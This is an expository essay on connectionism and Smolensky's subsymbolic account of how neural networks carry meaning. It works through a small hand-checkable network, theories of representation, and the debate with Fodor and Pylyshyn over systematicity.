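# Subsymbolic computation and the level at which neural networks carry meaning

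## Units, patterns and levels of description

Connectionism is a movement in cognitive science that models mental abilities with artificial neural networks, which are large collections of simple processing elements with weighted connections between them. Subsymbolic computation, a term the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky introduced in the 1980s, is one account of what these networks do. It holds that a concept such as coffee corresponds to a pattern over many elements in a network, not to any single element. Philosophers and psychologists have argued over this account ever since, at first about models with a few dozen elements and now also about the networks inside language models, whose internal states researchers can record and alter.

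The background to subsymbolic computation is the classical view of the mind, which dominated cognitive science when connectionism revived. On that view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes it, the mind holds information as strings of symbols, much as a computer's memory does, and thinks by producing new strings in sequence according to a program. *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) separates two roles of a symbol in this tradition, referring to something in the world and being an object that the program manipulates. A program can copy, move and compare the symbol for dogs by its form alone.

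In 1986 David Rumelhart, James McClelland and a group of colleagues published two volumes called *Parallel Distributed Processing*, which proposed networks as an alternative to symbol processing. Rogers and McClelland, looking back more than twenty-five years later, present the volumes as a response to that approach's shortcomings. Part of the case, made in the opening chapter, *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, was about speed. Neurons are slow, and recognising a single word would take a vast number of small steps if they had to follow one another. Yet people get faster when they have more clues to take into account. This suggested to McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton that a great many simple elements work at once.

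### A network small enough to check by hand

Each unit in a neural network holds a number called its activation. Each connection from one unit to another has a number called its weight, and the sender's influence on the receiver is the sender's activation times that weight. The receiver adds up these influences and applies a simple rule to the sum to set its own activation. In the simplest case, its activation is 1 if the sum passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. Input units get their activations from outside the network, output units give the answer, and hidden units lie in between.

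A toy example, slightly simplified from *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986), another chapter of the same work, shows why a network may need hidden units. The network must distinguish the English words *wig* and *leg* from the non-words *weg* and *lig*. It has four input units, for w, l, i and e (every string ends in g, so g needs no unit), and an output unit that should switch on only for the words. Suppose the input units connect directly to the output unit. For the output unit to switch on for *wig*, the weights from w and i must add up to more than the threshold, and for *leg* the weights from l and e must do the same. The four weights together must therefore exceed twice the threshold. But for the output unit to stay off for *weg* and *lig*, the weights from w and e must add up to no more than the threshold, and so must the weights from l and i. The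 same four weights can therefore total at most twice the threshold, so no choice of weights meets both conditions.

Three hidden units can solve the problem. Unit A switches on if the string has an i or an l, unit B if it has a w or an e, and unit C if it has a w. Each can have weights of 1 from its letters and a threshold of 0.5. The output unit has weights of 1 from A, 1 from B and 0 from C, and a threshold of 1.5.

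| String | A | B | C | Sum at the output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *wig* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | on |
| *leg* | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | on |
| *weg* | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | off |
| *lig* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | off |

Here a person picked the weights, but in most networks a learning procedure sets them, commonly backpropagation. The weights start at random values. The procedure presents an input, compares the network's output with the desired one, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that would shrink the difference. It does this many thousands of times over a set of examples, and if training goes well, the network also handles inputs that were not in the set. The examples specify what the output units should do but not what the hidden units should do, so researchers have to find out afterwards what the hidden units have come to stand for. This problem does not arise in networks without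 hidden units. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) point out in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* that such networks have no internal representation and must use the coding that the outside world supplies.

A network stores what it has learned in its weights. McClelland and his co-authors stress that the network keeps no copy of an inactive pattern, only connection strengths that can re-create it.

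### Patterns as vectors

An activity pattern is the activations of several units at one moment, such as the row for *wig* in the table, (1, 1, 1). It can be treated as a vector, which is a point in a space with one dimension for each unit. Two patterns add entry by entry, so (1, 0, 2) plus (0, 1, 1) is (1, 1, 3). The dot product of two vectors multiplies matching entries and sums the results, so the dot product of (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0) is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. The output unit in the example computes this same sum, with its weights as one of the two vectors. Every unit that adds up weighted inputs takes a dot product.

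A direction is a fixed pattern of proportions among units, and an activity pattern can contain more or less of it. For example, two units whose activations can take any value, positive or negative, have u = (0.6, 0.8) and v = (0.8, −0.6) among their possible directions. Each has length 1, and their dot product is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so they are at right angles. Adding 2 parts of u to 5 parts of v gives the pattern (5.2, −1.4). Neither activation equals 2 or 5, so inspecting the units one at a time would not reveal the amounts. But the pattern's dot product with u is 3.12 − 1.12 = 2, and with v it is 4.16 + 0.84 = 5, which recovers both amounts exactly. If the directions were not at right angles, each dot product would also include a contribution from the other direction.

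Bau (2024) observes in the course notes *Geometry of Distributed Representations* that single units are also directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and that these too are at right angles. Reading one unit is therefore a special case of reading a direction. Experiments are needed to determine whether a trained network favours single-unit directions.

### One unit for each thing, or many

In a local representation, one unit stands for one thing. A local code for the four strings would take four hidden units, each on for only one string. In a distributed representation, each thing is a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. The code in the table is distributed, with A on for three of the strings, B for three and C for two. It uses only one unit fewer than the local code, but the difference grows quickly, because *n* on-off units have 2ⁿ possible patterns, while *n* local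 units can stand for only *n* things.

Hinton and colleagues also showed that a distributed code can become more precise as its units become less selective. In one example, units encode the position of a dot on a plane, and each unit is on whenever the dot is within its own circular zone. As the dot moves along a straight line, the activity pattern changes each time it enters or leaves a zone, so the code is more precise when the line crosses more zones. The number crossed is proportional to the total number of zones times their radius, so larger, overlapping zones locate the dot better. For an item with *k* dimensions, precision grows as *n r*ᵏ⁻¹, where *n* is the number of units and *r* is the radius of a zone. With six dimensions, doubling the radius multiplies precision by 32. The drawbacks are that crowded items become hard to tell apart, and that neighbouring items, which activate similar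 units, tend to have similar effects whether or not they should.

What a network learns about one thing should often affect its expectations about similar things. If a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by changing the weights that lead out of the chimpanzee pattern, and the gorilla pattern overlaps with it, the expectation about gorillas also shifts without any extra mechanism. A local network, which has a separate unit for each thing, can imitate this by letting activation spread to the units for similar things. Hinton and his co-authors admit that such a network is hard to distinguish cleanly from a distributed one. The 1986 volumes contain both kinds. McClelland's model of two street gangs, the Jets and the Sharks, is local, with one unit for each gang member.

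### What it takes for a state to stand for something

Symbols, patterns and units have both syntactic and semantic properties. Syntactic properties are the ones the machinery responds to, such as the shape and order of the letters in a written word or the size of an activation. Semantic properties concern meaning, including what the item refers to and whether it represents that thing accurately. Philosophers also distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the physical state that does the representing, from its content, which is what the state represents. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers who study the insides of trained networks blur vehicle and content when they use "feature" to mean sometimes a neuron or a direction and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve or a positive sentiment.

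A state is semantically interpretable if we can fairly say it has content. A workable test is whether the state correlates with something, the rest of the system uses it to stand for that thing, and changing it changes behaviour accordingly. The toy network can be checked against all three conditions.

Correlation is easy to find, and it is usually measured by mutual information, I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X in bits and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. If the four strings are equally likely, there is one bit of uncertainty about whether a string is a word. Knowing unit A removes 0.31 of that bit, and knowing both A and B removes all of it. Unit C carries no information about whether the string is a word, but it carries a full bit about the first letter. All three units therefore carry information about something, as nearly any state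 of any system does. A heart rate carries information about excitement, so it represents excitement on the loosest notion of representation that *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes.

A network can carry information without using it. The output unit gives C a weight of zero, so the information about the first letter is present but unused. Information can also be present in a form that later stages cannot yet use. For example, the signals leaving the retina already determine which object is in view, but the brain has to process them much further before the object's identity is easy to read off. The use also has to be of the right kind. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a map of Toronto. Someone who mops up spilled milk with the map is not using the information it carries about the streets, as someone navigating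 by it would be.

In the last part of the test, we give the network *weg*, which produces the pattern (0, 1, 1), and force A to 1. The pattern becomes (1, 1, 1), the pattern for *wig*, and the output unit switches on, as the interpretation predicts. Forcing C from 1 to 0 would not have changed the output. The same intervention shows that the state can be wrong, since the network now treats a non-word as a word. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, makes the possibility of misrepresentation a separate criterion, alongside information and use. Yetman instead requires that the state play a part in the mechanism behind robust behaviour towards the thing represented, and he claims only that his conditions are sufficient. Baker and his co-authors, who come from neuroscience, computer science and philosophy, decline to settle on one definition of representation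 because different fields need the word for different purposes. The stricter notions are more useful in a dispute about which parts of a network carry meaning, because every unit and every pattern would qualify if correlation were enough.

The state that passes the test need not be a unit. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a 2024 experiment by Geiger and colleagues on a network that judged whether two pairs of objects showed the same relation, meaning that the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. Psychologists had proposed a natural procedure for this task: judge each pair, then compare the two verdicts. The researchers looked for groups of hidden units that held the verdicts and found none. When they rotated the axes of the hidden layer, and so read directions instead of units, they found the verdicts, and the network's causal structure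 matched the proposed procedure. This result depends on which redescriptions of the network are allowed. A rotation is a modest one, but with enough freedom one could find almost any procedure in a network.

### Transformers

Most language models today are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector with hundreds or thousands of entries. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The first part, attention, lets the vector at one position take in information from the vectors at other positions, so that the vector for "bank" can reflect an earlier "river". The second part, a small network, works on each position separately. It takes dot products of the vector with many sets of weights, applies a simple non-linear rule to each result, and turns the outcome back into a vector of the original length.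 Each part adds its result to the running vector. People usually call the units in the middle of the small network the transformer's neurons, and these units correspond to A, B and C above. After the last layer, the model scores each token in the vocabulary as a possible next token by taking the dot product of the final vector with a vector stored for that token. A researcher can therefore look for meaning in single neurons or in directions, either among the neurons or in the running vector.

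### Levels

We can describe the toy network by its activations, weights and thresholds, or we can say that it recognises *wig* and *leg* as words. Smolensky calls the level of the concepts that people consciously use for a task the conceptual level, and the level of units and their activations the subconceptual level. He places the subconceptual level above the level of actual neurons, since the units of these models are not meant as faithful copies of brain cells. Unit A has its own meaning, "anything but *weg*", but readers have no use for such a concept.

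In a network this small both descriptions are exact. For networks that model real cognition, McClelland and colleagues expected that the rules and categories of ordinary psychology would often be approximations to what the units do. They compared their work to subatomic physics, which describes the inner structure of atoms without denying that atoms exist. The classical view placed the meaningful parts of a system and the exact laws that govern it at the same level, but on this account they can be at different levels. Most of the later dispute is about whether the meaningful parts of a network are single units or patterns over many units, and whether the exact laws hold at that same level.

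## Smolensky's view that concepts are patterns over many units

Smolensky's 1988 article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* was the fullest early statement of the subsymbolic view. He wanted to state clearly what connectionists were claiming, but he left open whether it was true. He thought a serious empirical test was probably at least a decade away, and he doubted whether networks yet had enough computational power for high-level tasks.

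### Two processors

Sciences and legal systems put knowledge into sentences because many people, including those with little experience, have to be able to find, check and apply it. Someone who follows such sentences step by step, like a physics student working through a newly learned method, is using what Smolensky calls the conscious rule interpreter. The rules are written in terms of the concepts that people consciously use for the task, and an ordinary computer program models this kind of thinking well.

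Perception, practised movement, fluent speech and an expert's sense of the right move in a game come instead from what Smolensky calls the intuitive processor. Classical cognitive scientists generally assumed that it works much like the conscious rule interpreter, but without awareness. Smolensky splits this assumption into two hypotheses and rejects both. According to (4a), the intuitive processor runs programs made of language-like rules, interpreting them one after another. According to (4b), the symbols in these programs refer to essentially the same concepts that people use consciously. He does not try to refute either hypothesis, but reports why connectionists were dissatisfied with them: the resulting programs were too brittle to match human expertise, writing down common sense as rules seemed impractical, and neither hypothesis had explained much about how the brain represents knowledge.

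Smolensky proposes hypothesis (8a) in place of (4a). The state of the intuitive processor at any moment is a vector of numbers, one for each unit, and a differential equation determines how fast each number changes given all the others. The weights are the parameters of this equation, so they play the role of a computer program. Another equation determines how the weights change during learning.

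Smolensky's account of what the numbers mean is hypothesis (8b), on which the intuitive processor represents conscious concepts in distributed form, as complex patterns of activity over many units. He rejects the simpler hypothesis (9), on which each unit stands for a concept of the kind a word expresses and each weight records how strongly two concepts are associated. He grants that such networks may be adequate for modelling how quickly people name words or how context affects the letters they perceive, but he thinks they could not answer questions or judge whether a sentence is grammatical. Intuitive thought is extremely complex when described in terms of concepts, he argues, and that complexity has to come from either the meanings of a system's elements or the operations on them. Classical programs keep the meanings simple, with one symbol for one concept, and allow almost any operation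 on the symbols. Under (8a) the operations are little more than weighted sums, so the meanings must be more complex than those of words.

This argument shows that (9) fits poorly with (8a), but it doesn't show that (9) is false. A group of connectionists at the University of Rochester kept one unit for each concept and made the units more powerful, so that each could run a few lines of simple code. Smolensky mentions them in a note and sets them aside as a different research programme.

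His remaining hypothesis, (8c), is that complete, formal and precise descriptions of the intuitive processor are generally tractable only at the subconceptual level. A description in terms of concepts will be incomplete, informal or only approximately right. This is because a model specifies how units affect each other, whereas a theorist has to work out how whole patterns do. Suppose the patterns for two concepts each send a total input of 0.6 to a unit whose threshold is 1. Neither pattern alone switches the unit on, but the two together do. The joint effect of the two concepts is therefore not the sum of their separate effects, and a law stated only in terms of concepts would miss this. If the unit simply took on the value of its input, the effects would add up exactly. Smolensky points out that in a network made only of such linear units, the laws for patterns have the same form as the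 laws for units. But linear networks can do very little, and most useful networks are non-linear, so laws of the same kind hold for their patterns only approximately.

### What a unit stands for

Smolensky held that concepts are patterns over many units, and that a single unit means something finer than a concept. He writes in his abstract that the numerical variables correspond to fine-grained features. Readers sometimes misread him as holding that single units mean nothing, because he puts concepts in patterns.

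His example is Rumelhart and McClelland's 1986 model, which turns the root form of an English verb into its past tense. Described in terms of concepts, the model deals with words such as "go" and "went". Its units, however, stand for features of sounds in context, such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". A sound is rounded if the speaker rounds the lips, and front or back depending on the position of the tongue, so this unit responds to a rounded sound between a front one and a back one. Speakers don't think about this feature when they say "went", but it is a definite property of speech. The pattern for "go" is spread over many such units.

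Rumelhart and McClelland took these features from linguistics. When a network trains its own hidden units, their meanings are harder to state. In one of the commentaries, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus observed that we can always interpret a hidden unit at a given activation as standing for all the inputs that produce that activation. This set need not match any feature we could pick out independently of the rest of the input. Smolensky agreed, and concluded that the lower level has clean processes and messy interpretations, while the upper level has the reverse.

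Smolensky denies that units mean nothing and claims that they mean something finer than concepts. He also claims that exact laws hold only among units, though in the qualified form of (8c) and only for the intuitive processor. Neither claim implies the other. In a linear network, the units could stand for fine features of speech and the patterns would still obey exact laws. The equations governing the units would also be the same if the units meant nothing, or if each stood for a whole concept. A researcher who finds a recognisable fine-grained feature in a hidden unit therefore has evidence for the claim about meaning but not for the claim about laws.

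### When a state represents correctly

If patterns and units stand for things, they can represent them accurately or inaccurately. Smolensky approaches the question of accuracy by asking which physical systems are cognitive. He proposes that a system is cognitive only if it keeps many goal conditions satisfied in many environments. A river responds sensitively to its surroundings, but the only condition it meets across a wide range of them is that it flows downhill. A cockroach keeps its food intake, oxygen intake and chance of being squashed within narrow limits across a wide range of surroundings. Smolensky adds in hypothesis (22) that, to the extent that a system meets its goals, its internal states accurately represent the corresponding states of the environment, relative to those goals. If the goal is to predict missing information from partial information, a state is accurate to the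 extent that it leads to correct predictions.

Smolensky contrasts this with Jerry Fodor's account of how a symbol system preserves truth. If a system holds *p* and *if p then q*, a rule of logic lets it produce *q* and guarantees that *q* is true if the other two are. Another theory has to explain how the system came to hold *if p then q*. In a network, learning extracts information from the environment and stores it in the weights, so a single account explains both where the knowledge came from and why the inferences tend to be right.

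As a result, errors generally have no particular location. In the toy network for *wig* and *leg*, we could trace a wrong answer to unit A. Smolensky thinks we can't do this in general, because each state belongs to a large causal system that meets its goals or fails as a whole. He compares such a system to a scientific theory, whose failed predictions seldom show which part is wrong.

Hypothesis (22) gives a condition for a state to represent the environment accurately, but it refers to "corresponding environmental states" without explaining what determines which state corresponds to what. The philosopher William Lycan, who was otherwise fairly sympathetic, called Smolensky's account of mental reference extremely vague and apparently circular. Smolensky had offered the account only as points for further analysis.

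### Why mutual simulation does not settle the matter

An ordinary computer can simulate a network, which is how researchers ran nearly all the networks of the 1980s, and a network can simulate an ordinary computer. Smolensky argues that the symbolic and subsymbolic views still cannot both be true, even if the symbolic program is placed at one level and the network below it. He considers each direction of simulation separately.

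If a network carries out a symbolic program exactly, the program gives a complete and precise conceptual account of the network, so (8c) is false. The network would merely implement the program and add nothing that a psychologist needs to know. If instead a symbolic program simulates a network, its symbols stand for activations and weights. By (8b) these do not have the meanings of conscious concepts, so (4b) is false. In both cases we can translate one machine's program to run on the other, but the translation is not the kind of program that the other view posits.

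Smolensky's argument relies on the claims about meaning. He says that if the two sides disagreed only about the type of machine, as (4a) and (8a) do, the dispute would disappear because each machine can simulate the other. Several commentators replied that a symbolic theory need not include (4b). Louise Antony and Joseph Levine noted that phonologists break words into units that ordinary speakers never think about, and that some theories of meaning broke "kill" down into primitives that few speakers would recognise. These theories are symbolic, but their symbols are finer than conscious concepts.

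Smolensky answered that the meaning of the basic elements and the type of computation are independent of each other, which gives four combinations.

| | Symbol manipulation | Simple numerical units |
|---|---|---|
| **Elements stand for conscious concepts** | Classical programs, such as models of people learning a skill from taught rules | Local networks |
| **Elements stand for something finer** | Much of theoretical linguistics | Subsymbolic networks |

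Smolensky's argument is about the top left and bottom right cells. He leaves out linguistics because a theory whose symbols can stand for anything, and whose operations can be of any complexity, can do whatever the other three can. A program that simulates a network would count as such a theory. He says scientists accept constraints in the hope that these will lead them to the truth, and that connectionists had found new learning principles by accepting theirs. This is a fair defence of a research strategy, but leaving out linguistics also means that his incompatibility argument does not apply to a symbolic theory of intuition with fine-grained symbols. Linguists already had such theories.

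### The comparison with physics

Smolensky considers descriptions in terms of concepts approximate, and he compares them to classical mechanics. Classical mechanics is strictly false if quantum mechanics is true, but physicists still need it to explain most everyday events. He uses the comparison to deny that the conceptual and subconceptual levels are related like the levels of a computer. A computer's lower level guarantees that a program in a high-level language describes the machine exactly, so a programmer can ignore the circuits. Quantum theory implies only that Newton's laws hold to a certain accuracy under certain conditions, and it explains why they fail elsewhere. In his reply to the commentators, Smolensky calls the relation in the computer "implementation" and the one in physics "refinement".

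Physicists recover Newtonian mechanics from the deeper theory by letting masses become very large and speeds very small. Smolensky suggests that symbolic descriptions emerge from networks in a similar way, as the number of units or the strength of the connections grows without limit, as the network gets unlimited time to settle, and as the overlap between stored patterns shrinks to zero. He gives no general proof. His strongest example is a small network that answers questions about one electrical circuit. Given a well-posed question and unlimited time, the network always gives the answer that follows from the laws of circuits, but with less time or inconsistent information its answers can violate those laws.

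The approximation is best for conscious rule following, which Smolensky wants to model with the same kind of network as intuition. The network would store a verbal rule as an activity pattern. When a situation matched the rule's condition, the part of the pattern representing that condition would activate the rest, and the network would carry out the action. It would recall one rule at a time, which would explain why deliberate reasoning is slow and serial. With practice, the weights would change so that the situation produced the response directly, before the network could recall the rule. Smolensky also conjectures that people are conscious only of patterns that extend over large regions of the network and stay stable for a relatively long time. If so, an expert loses awareness of the rule because its pattern no longer forms. He admits that nobody could yet build the language processing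 this requires.

### The commentators on the level

Some readers thought Smolensky wanted to abolish symbols, and others thought he had reduced networks to a way of implementing them. Antony and Levine argued that he had to choose between these positions. If the structure of symbols helps to explain what the network does, the network implements a symbol system. If it does not, symbolic theories get only the inputs and outputs right, and the explanations they give are fantasy. Smolensky called the assumption behind this dilemma the Extremist Fallacy. In his view, which he calls limitivist, a theory can be literally false and still explain, provided that a deeper theory shows why it is nearly right.

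In *From connectionism to eliminativism*, Stich pushed Smolensky towards abolishing symbols. Stich took Smolensky's phrase "complete, formal and precise" to mean that the real, exceptionless laws of cognition hold only at the subconceptual level. His example of an abolished object was caloric, the fluid that Lavoisier took to be the cause of heat. The theory of caloric explained and predicted a good deal, but scientists concluded that caloric did not exist when a more accurate theory without it replaced the old one. Copernicus, however, replaced Ptolemy's theory without showing that its planets were unreal, and Stich admits that no accepted rule separates the two kinds of case. He thinks symbols are more like caloric. When a person stops believing that the hippie touched the debutante, a symbolic model adds a negation sign to a discrete structure in memory. In a network, weights change throughout,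 and no stable cluster of elements stands for the proposition before and after the change.

Smolensky replied that the study of heat is a strange example for Stich to choose, because the kinetic theory vindicated thermodynamics and refined it. He conceded that the heat fluid was gone, and that symbols would probably lose their hard, stable existence in the same way and become abstract products of lower-level activity. He and Stich disagree less than the labels suggest, since both expect the discrete symbols of classical programs to disappear. They differ over whether the patterns that remain should be called symbols. Stich's examples do not settle this, because they concern beliefs and concepts stored in the weights, whereas Smolensky identifies concepts with patterns of activity.

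Eric Dietrich and Chris Fields attacked the exactness claim. They argued that, given the equations for the units and a fixed mapping from patterns to concepts, anyone with enough time could calculate the behaviour of the concepts to any precision. Smolensky answered that they had overlooked the word "tractable" in (8c). He had never denied that such descriptions exist in principle, only that they are simple enough to use in models and explanations. On this reading, (8c) is a claim about which descriptions scientists can use, which is weaker than Stich's claim about where the laws of cognition are.

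The philosophers Andrew Woodfield and Adam Morton thought the contest between paradigms was a distraction. They proposed that the brain might manipulate symbols by being a subsymbolic system, much as a person makes a contract by signing a name. Both systems would then be real, and each could have its own complete account. The higher level could also help explain the lower one. A child's hand, head and mouth movements make sense because the child is trying to eat jelly with a spoon, and a clumsy piece of reasoning may make sense only given what the thinker was trying to work out. Smolensky agreed that if symbols emerge from networks, they exist. But he questioned the contract analogy, because a signature has its effects when other people recognise it and act on it, and he could not see what in the brain would recognise the subsymbolic activity and give it the powers of a symbol.

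John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, found a subsymbolic level plausible enough to explore, but he asked whether a network's knowledge could be extended. One network in Smolensky's article infers the type of a room from features such as whether it contains an oven. McCarthy could not see how it would learn that the butler's pantry is the room between the kitchen and the dining room, since its inputs describe one room at a time. He also considered NETtalk, which learns to turn written English into speech by adjusting about 20,000 weights over long training. An English speaker who hears that the letter Q in Chinese names sounds like "ch" can use the fact at once, clearly without retuning thousands of connections. Smolensky's account of memorised rules suggests that a network might do the same by storing the sentence about Q as a pattern and consulting it. Quick learning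 would then depend on language ability, which Smolensky's networks did not yet have.

### The integrated architecture

In the early 1990s Smolensky developed Optimality Theory with the linguist Alan Prince, who had been one of his sharper critics in 1988. In this theory of grammar, languages share a set of constraints but rank them differently, and the grammatical form is the one that best satisfies the ranked constraints. *The Harmonic Mind* (2006), by Smolensky and Géraldine Legendre, places such grammars within their integrated connectionist/symbolic architecture. This is a single system with a lower level of units and weights and an upper level of symbol structures, such as a tree showing how the parts of a sentence fit together. Activity patterns realise these structures as tensor products, which are sums of products of vectors.

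The new architecture gives symbols a firmer place than they had in 1988. In language and other higher abilities, symbol structures and the functions defined over them are now part of the theory itself, and the network is designed to realise them. Smolensky still held that no symbol-manipulating procedure produces the result, because each step consists of activation spreading among units. Claim (8c) had covered every aspect of the intuitive processor, but it now mainly concerns how the processor computes. Fine-grained meanings for single units are no longer important, since the vector products work whatever each unit stands for. A word also contributes the same vector wherever it fills the same role, whereas in 1988 the pattern for coffee depended on whether it was in a cup or a can.

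## The classicist view that networks at best implement symbol systems

Smolensky gave symbol structures a firmer place in his later work partly in answer to the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn. Their critique of connectionism, *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, appeared in 1988, the same year as his own article. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a network could explain thought only by serving as the machinery for a symbol system, much as a computer's circuits do for a program. They did not deny that networks could do what minds do, but on their view connectionism would be a theory of the machinery, and psychologists could go on describing the mind as they had before.

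Classicists agreed with connectionists that minds have internal states that represent the world, but disagreed about how these states relate to one another. In a network, the only relation between states is causal, with one sending activation to another. In a symbol system, one representation can also be part of another.

### What makes a system classical

Fodor and Pylyshyn compare two simple machines that infer A from A&B ("A and B"). One is a network of connected nodes, each a unit or group of units that stands for something. When the node labelled A&B switches on, it switches on the node labelled A. The other machine writes expressions on a tape and follows one rule: whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears, write P. On the tape, the representation of A&B contains the representation of A. In the network, the label "A&B" contains the letter A, but the node does not contain the A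 node. Swapping the network's labels would not change how it runs, whereas swapping the symbols on the tape would change what the other machine does.

They define a classical system by two properties that the tape machine has and the network lacks. The first is a combinatorial syntax and semantics, in which simple symbols combine into complex ones whose meaning depends on what the parts mean and how they fit together. The second is structure-sensitive processing, which means that an operation applies to a representation because of its form. The rule on the tape works on (A or B)&(C or D) just as it works on A&B, because both have the form P&Q.

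Fodor and Pylyshyn take these properties literally. The parts of a mental symbol have to correspond to physical states of the brain, and those states have to cause the behaviour. In 1990 Fodor and Brian McLaughlin made the notion of a part more exact by requiring that a classical constituent of an expression be physically present whenever the expression is. "Mary" is a classical constituent of "John loves Mary" because nobody can write the sentence without writing the name.

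### Why distributed representation does not help

A connectionist might object that the example is unfair because its nodes have no parts, whereas a pattern over many units has them. Fodor and Pylyshyn answer that having physical parts is not the same as having constituents. A printed word is made of many specks of ink, none of which means anything. Similarly, a pattern over a thousand units can stand for A&B without any part of it standing for A. Spreading a representation over units is a way of realising it in the network and doesn't determine how it combines with other representations.

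On Smolensky's view, a single unit has a meaning finer than a concept. The pattern for a cup might include a unit for having a handle. Fodor and Pylyshyn compare the relation between a concept and such features to that between a word and its definition. "Bachelor" means "unmarried man", but that phrase is not part of the word "bachelor" in the way that "Mary" is part of "John loves Mary". They add that classical theorists had long used fine-grained features to analyse speech sounds, vision and the meanings of words. The existence of subconceptual features therefore does not favour either kind of architecture, a point close to Antony and Levine's objection to Smolensky.

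A network could also have features for the roles that things play, so the thought that John loves Mary might be the set of active features John-as-lover, loving and Mary-as-loved. But if the features mark only who acts and who is acted on, the network can't distinguish some thoughts that have two clauses. The thought that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally activates John-as-agent, loving, Mary-as-patient, Bill-as-agent, hating and Sally-as-patient, and so does the thought that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary. Adding a feature for each combination, such as being the agent of a loving of Mary, would distinguish the two thoughts, but the number of features would approach the number of sentences in the language. Giving the features an internal structure would distinguish them with fewer features, but those features would then be classical symbols.

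### The arguments from productivity, systematicity and inference

The argument from productivity assumes that there is no limit in principle to the number of thoughts a person can have. A finite brain can manage this only by building complex representations out of simpler ones, using rules it can apply repeatedly, so mental representations must have constituents. Rumelhart and McClelland rejected the premise, pointing out that people can barely understand "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that people easily understand a sentence about the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat, which also puts clauses inside clauses. People also do better with more time or with pencil and paper, which suggests that they are limited by memory rather than by their knowledge of the language. But unlimited capacity is an idealisation, and Fodor and Pylyshyn preferred an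 argument that does not depend on it.

That argument concerns systematicity. Someone who learned English from a phrase book might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have this kind of gap, and Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that thinkers don't either.

1. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and thoughts in general come in families like this.
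2. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. If the two thoughts consist of the same parts, combined by the same rules, then a mind that can form one can form the other.
4. If each thought is a node without constituents, a mind could have either node without the other.
5. Nobody has offered any other explanation.

Therefore, mental representations have constituents, and the mind is a symbol system.

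The argument from inference is similar. Someone who can infer that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store" can also infer it from a sentence that lists three or four people. A classical system handles all these cases with one rule that extracts one part of a conjunction. In a network of unstructured nodes, each inference needs its own connection, so there could be minds that handle lists of two and four names but not three, yet nobody has such a mind.

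A connectionist could build only systematic networks by never adding a node for John loving Mary without adding one for Mary loving John. Fodor and Pylyshyn accept this but think it misses the point, because the connectionist would still have to explain what mechanism leads nature to produce only systematic minds. In their view, the only known mechanism that produces systematicity throughout a mind is a classical one.

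### The dilemma and the replies to it

Connectionists therefore face a dilemma. If a network lacks structured representations and structure-sensitive processes, it can't explain systematicity and is false as a theory of thought. If it has them, it implements a classical system, and psychologists learn nothing new about thinking from it. Fodor and Pylyshyn did not object to networks as theories of implementation. They thought most of the features that attracted people to networks, such as speed and resistance to damage, belonged at that level. They pointed out that in a VAX, a common computer of the time, electrical activity runs through almost the whole machine at once, but most programs still run one step at a time.

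Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, accepted that connectionism is a theory of implementation but denied that this makes it irrelevant to psychology. We can specify a program without mentioning the hardware, but the hardware limits which programs people could be using. For example, one way to add two numbers is to repeatedly take 1 from the second and give it to the first. Most people can add a million to a million in under a second, and neurons are far too slow to take a million successive steps in that time, so facts about neurons rule out the hypothesis that people add this way. Chater and Oaksford also noted that Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves relied on implementation to explain why human performance declines gradually. Fodor and Pylyshyn suggested that a rule might become partly active when its conditions nearly hold, with the details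 depending on how the brain implements the rules. A psychologist who accepts this needs the theory of implementation to predict what people do. This reply greatly weakens the objection that connectionism is "merely" implementation, but it does not explain systematicity without symbols, and Chater and Oaksford did not claim that it did.

David Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, objects that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument proves too much. They first show that a local network has no structured representations and then state that nothing changes if the nodes are patterns over many units. Since every network is either local or distributed, their conclusion should cover all networks, including those that implement classical systems, which everyone agrees do have structured representations. Chalmers thinks the mistake lies in the step from local to distributed networks. In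 a local network the unit for Mary stays in one place, and switching on the units for John, loving and Mary gives the same result whoever loves whom. In a network that implements a tape machine, the representation of Mary can appear in different places at different times. Other distributed networks have a similar freedom, because the pattern for a word can vary with its position in the sentence. Chalmers admits that this only makes structured representation possible, and that designers still have to exploit it.

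Read more charitably, the argument is that only systems with classical constituents can be systematic, and that a network has such constituents if it implements a classical system. Chalmers considers this reading and objects that it assumes what Fodor and Pylyshyn needed to prove. They did support the first claim, though, by arguing that no other explanation of systematicity was available. The charitable reading fixes the argument's logic, but a single network that was systematic without classical constituents would refute the argument.

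The philosophers Robert Matthews and Kenneth Aizawa argued that classicists must explain systematicity too. A symbol system could have a rule that only "John" can come before "loves" and only "Mary" or "Sally" can come after it. Its representations would have constituents and its processes could be sensitive to structure, yet it could represent John loving Mary and not Mary loving John. Constituents guarantee systematicity only if the same symbols can fill both positions. Fodor and Pylyshyn assume this when they suppose that "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases and that any noun phrase can go on either side of the verb. They cite evidence that children never treat the two positions differently, which makes the assumption plausible but doesn't explain why it holds.

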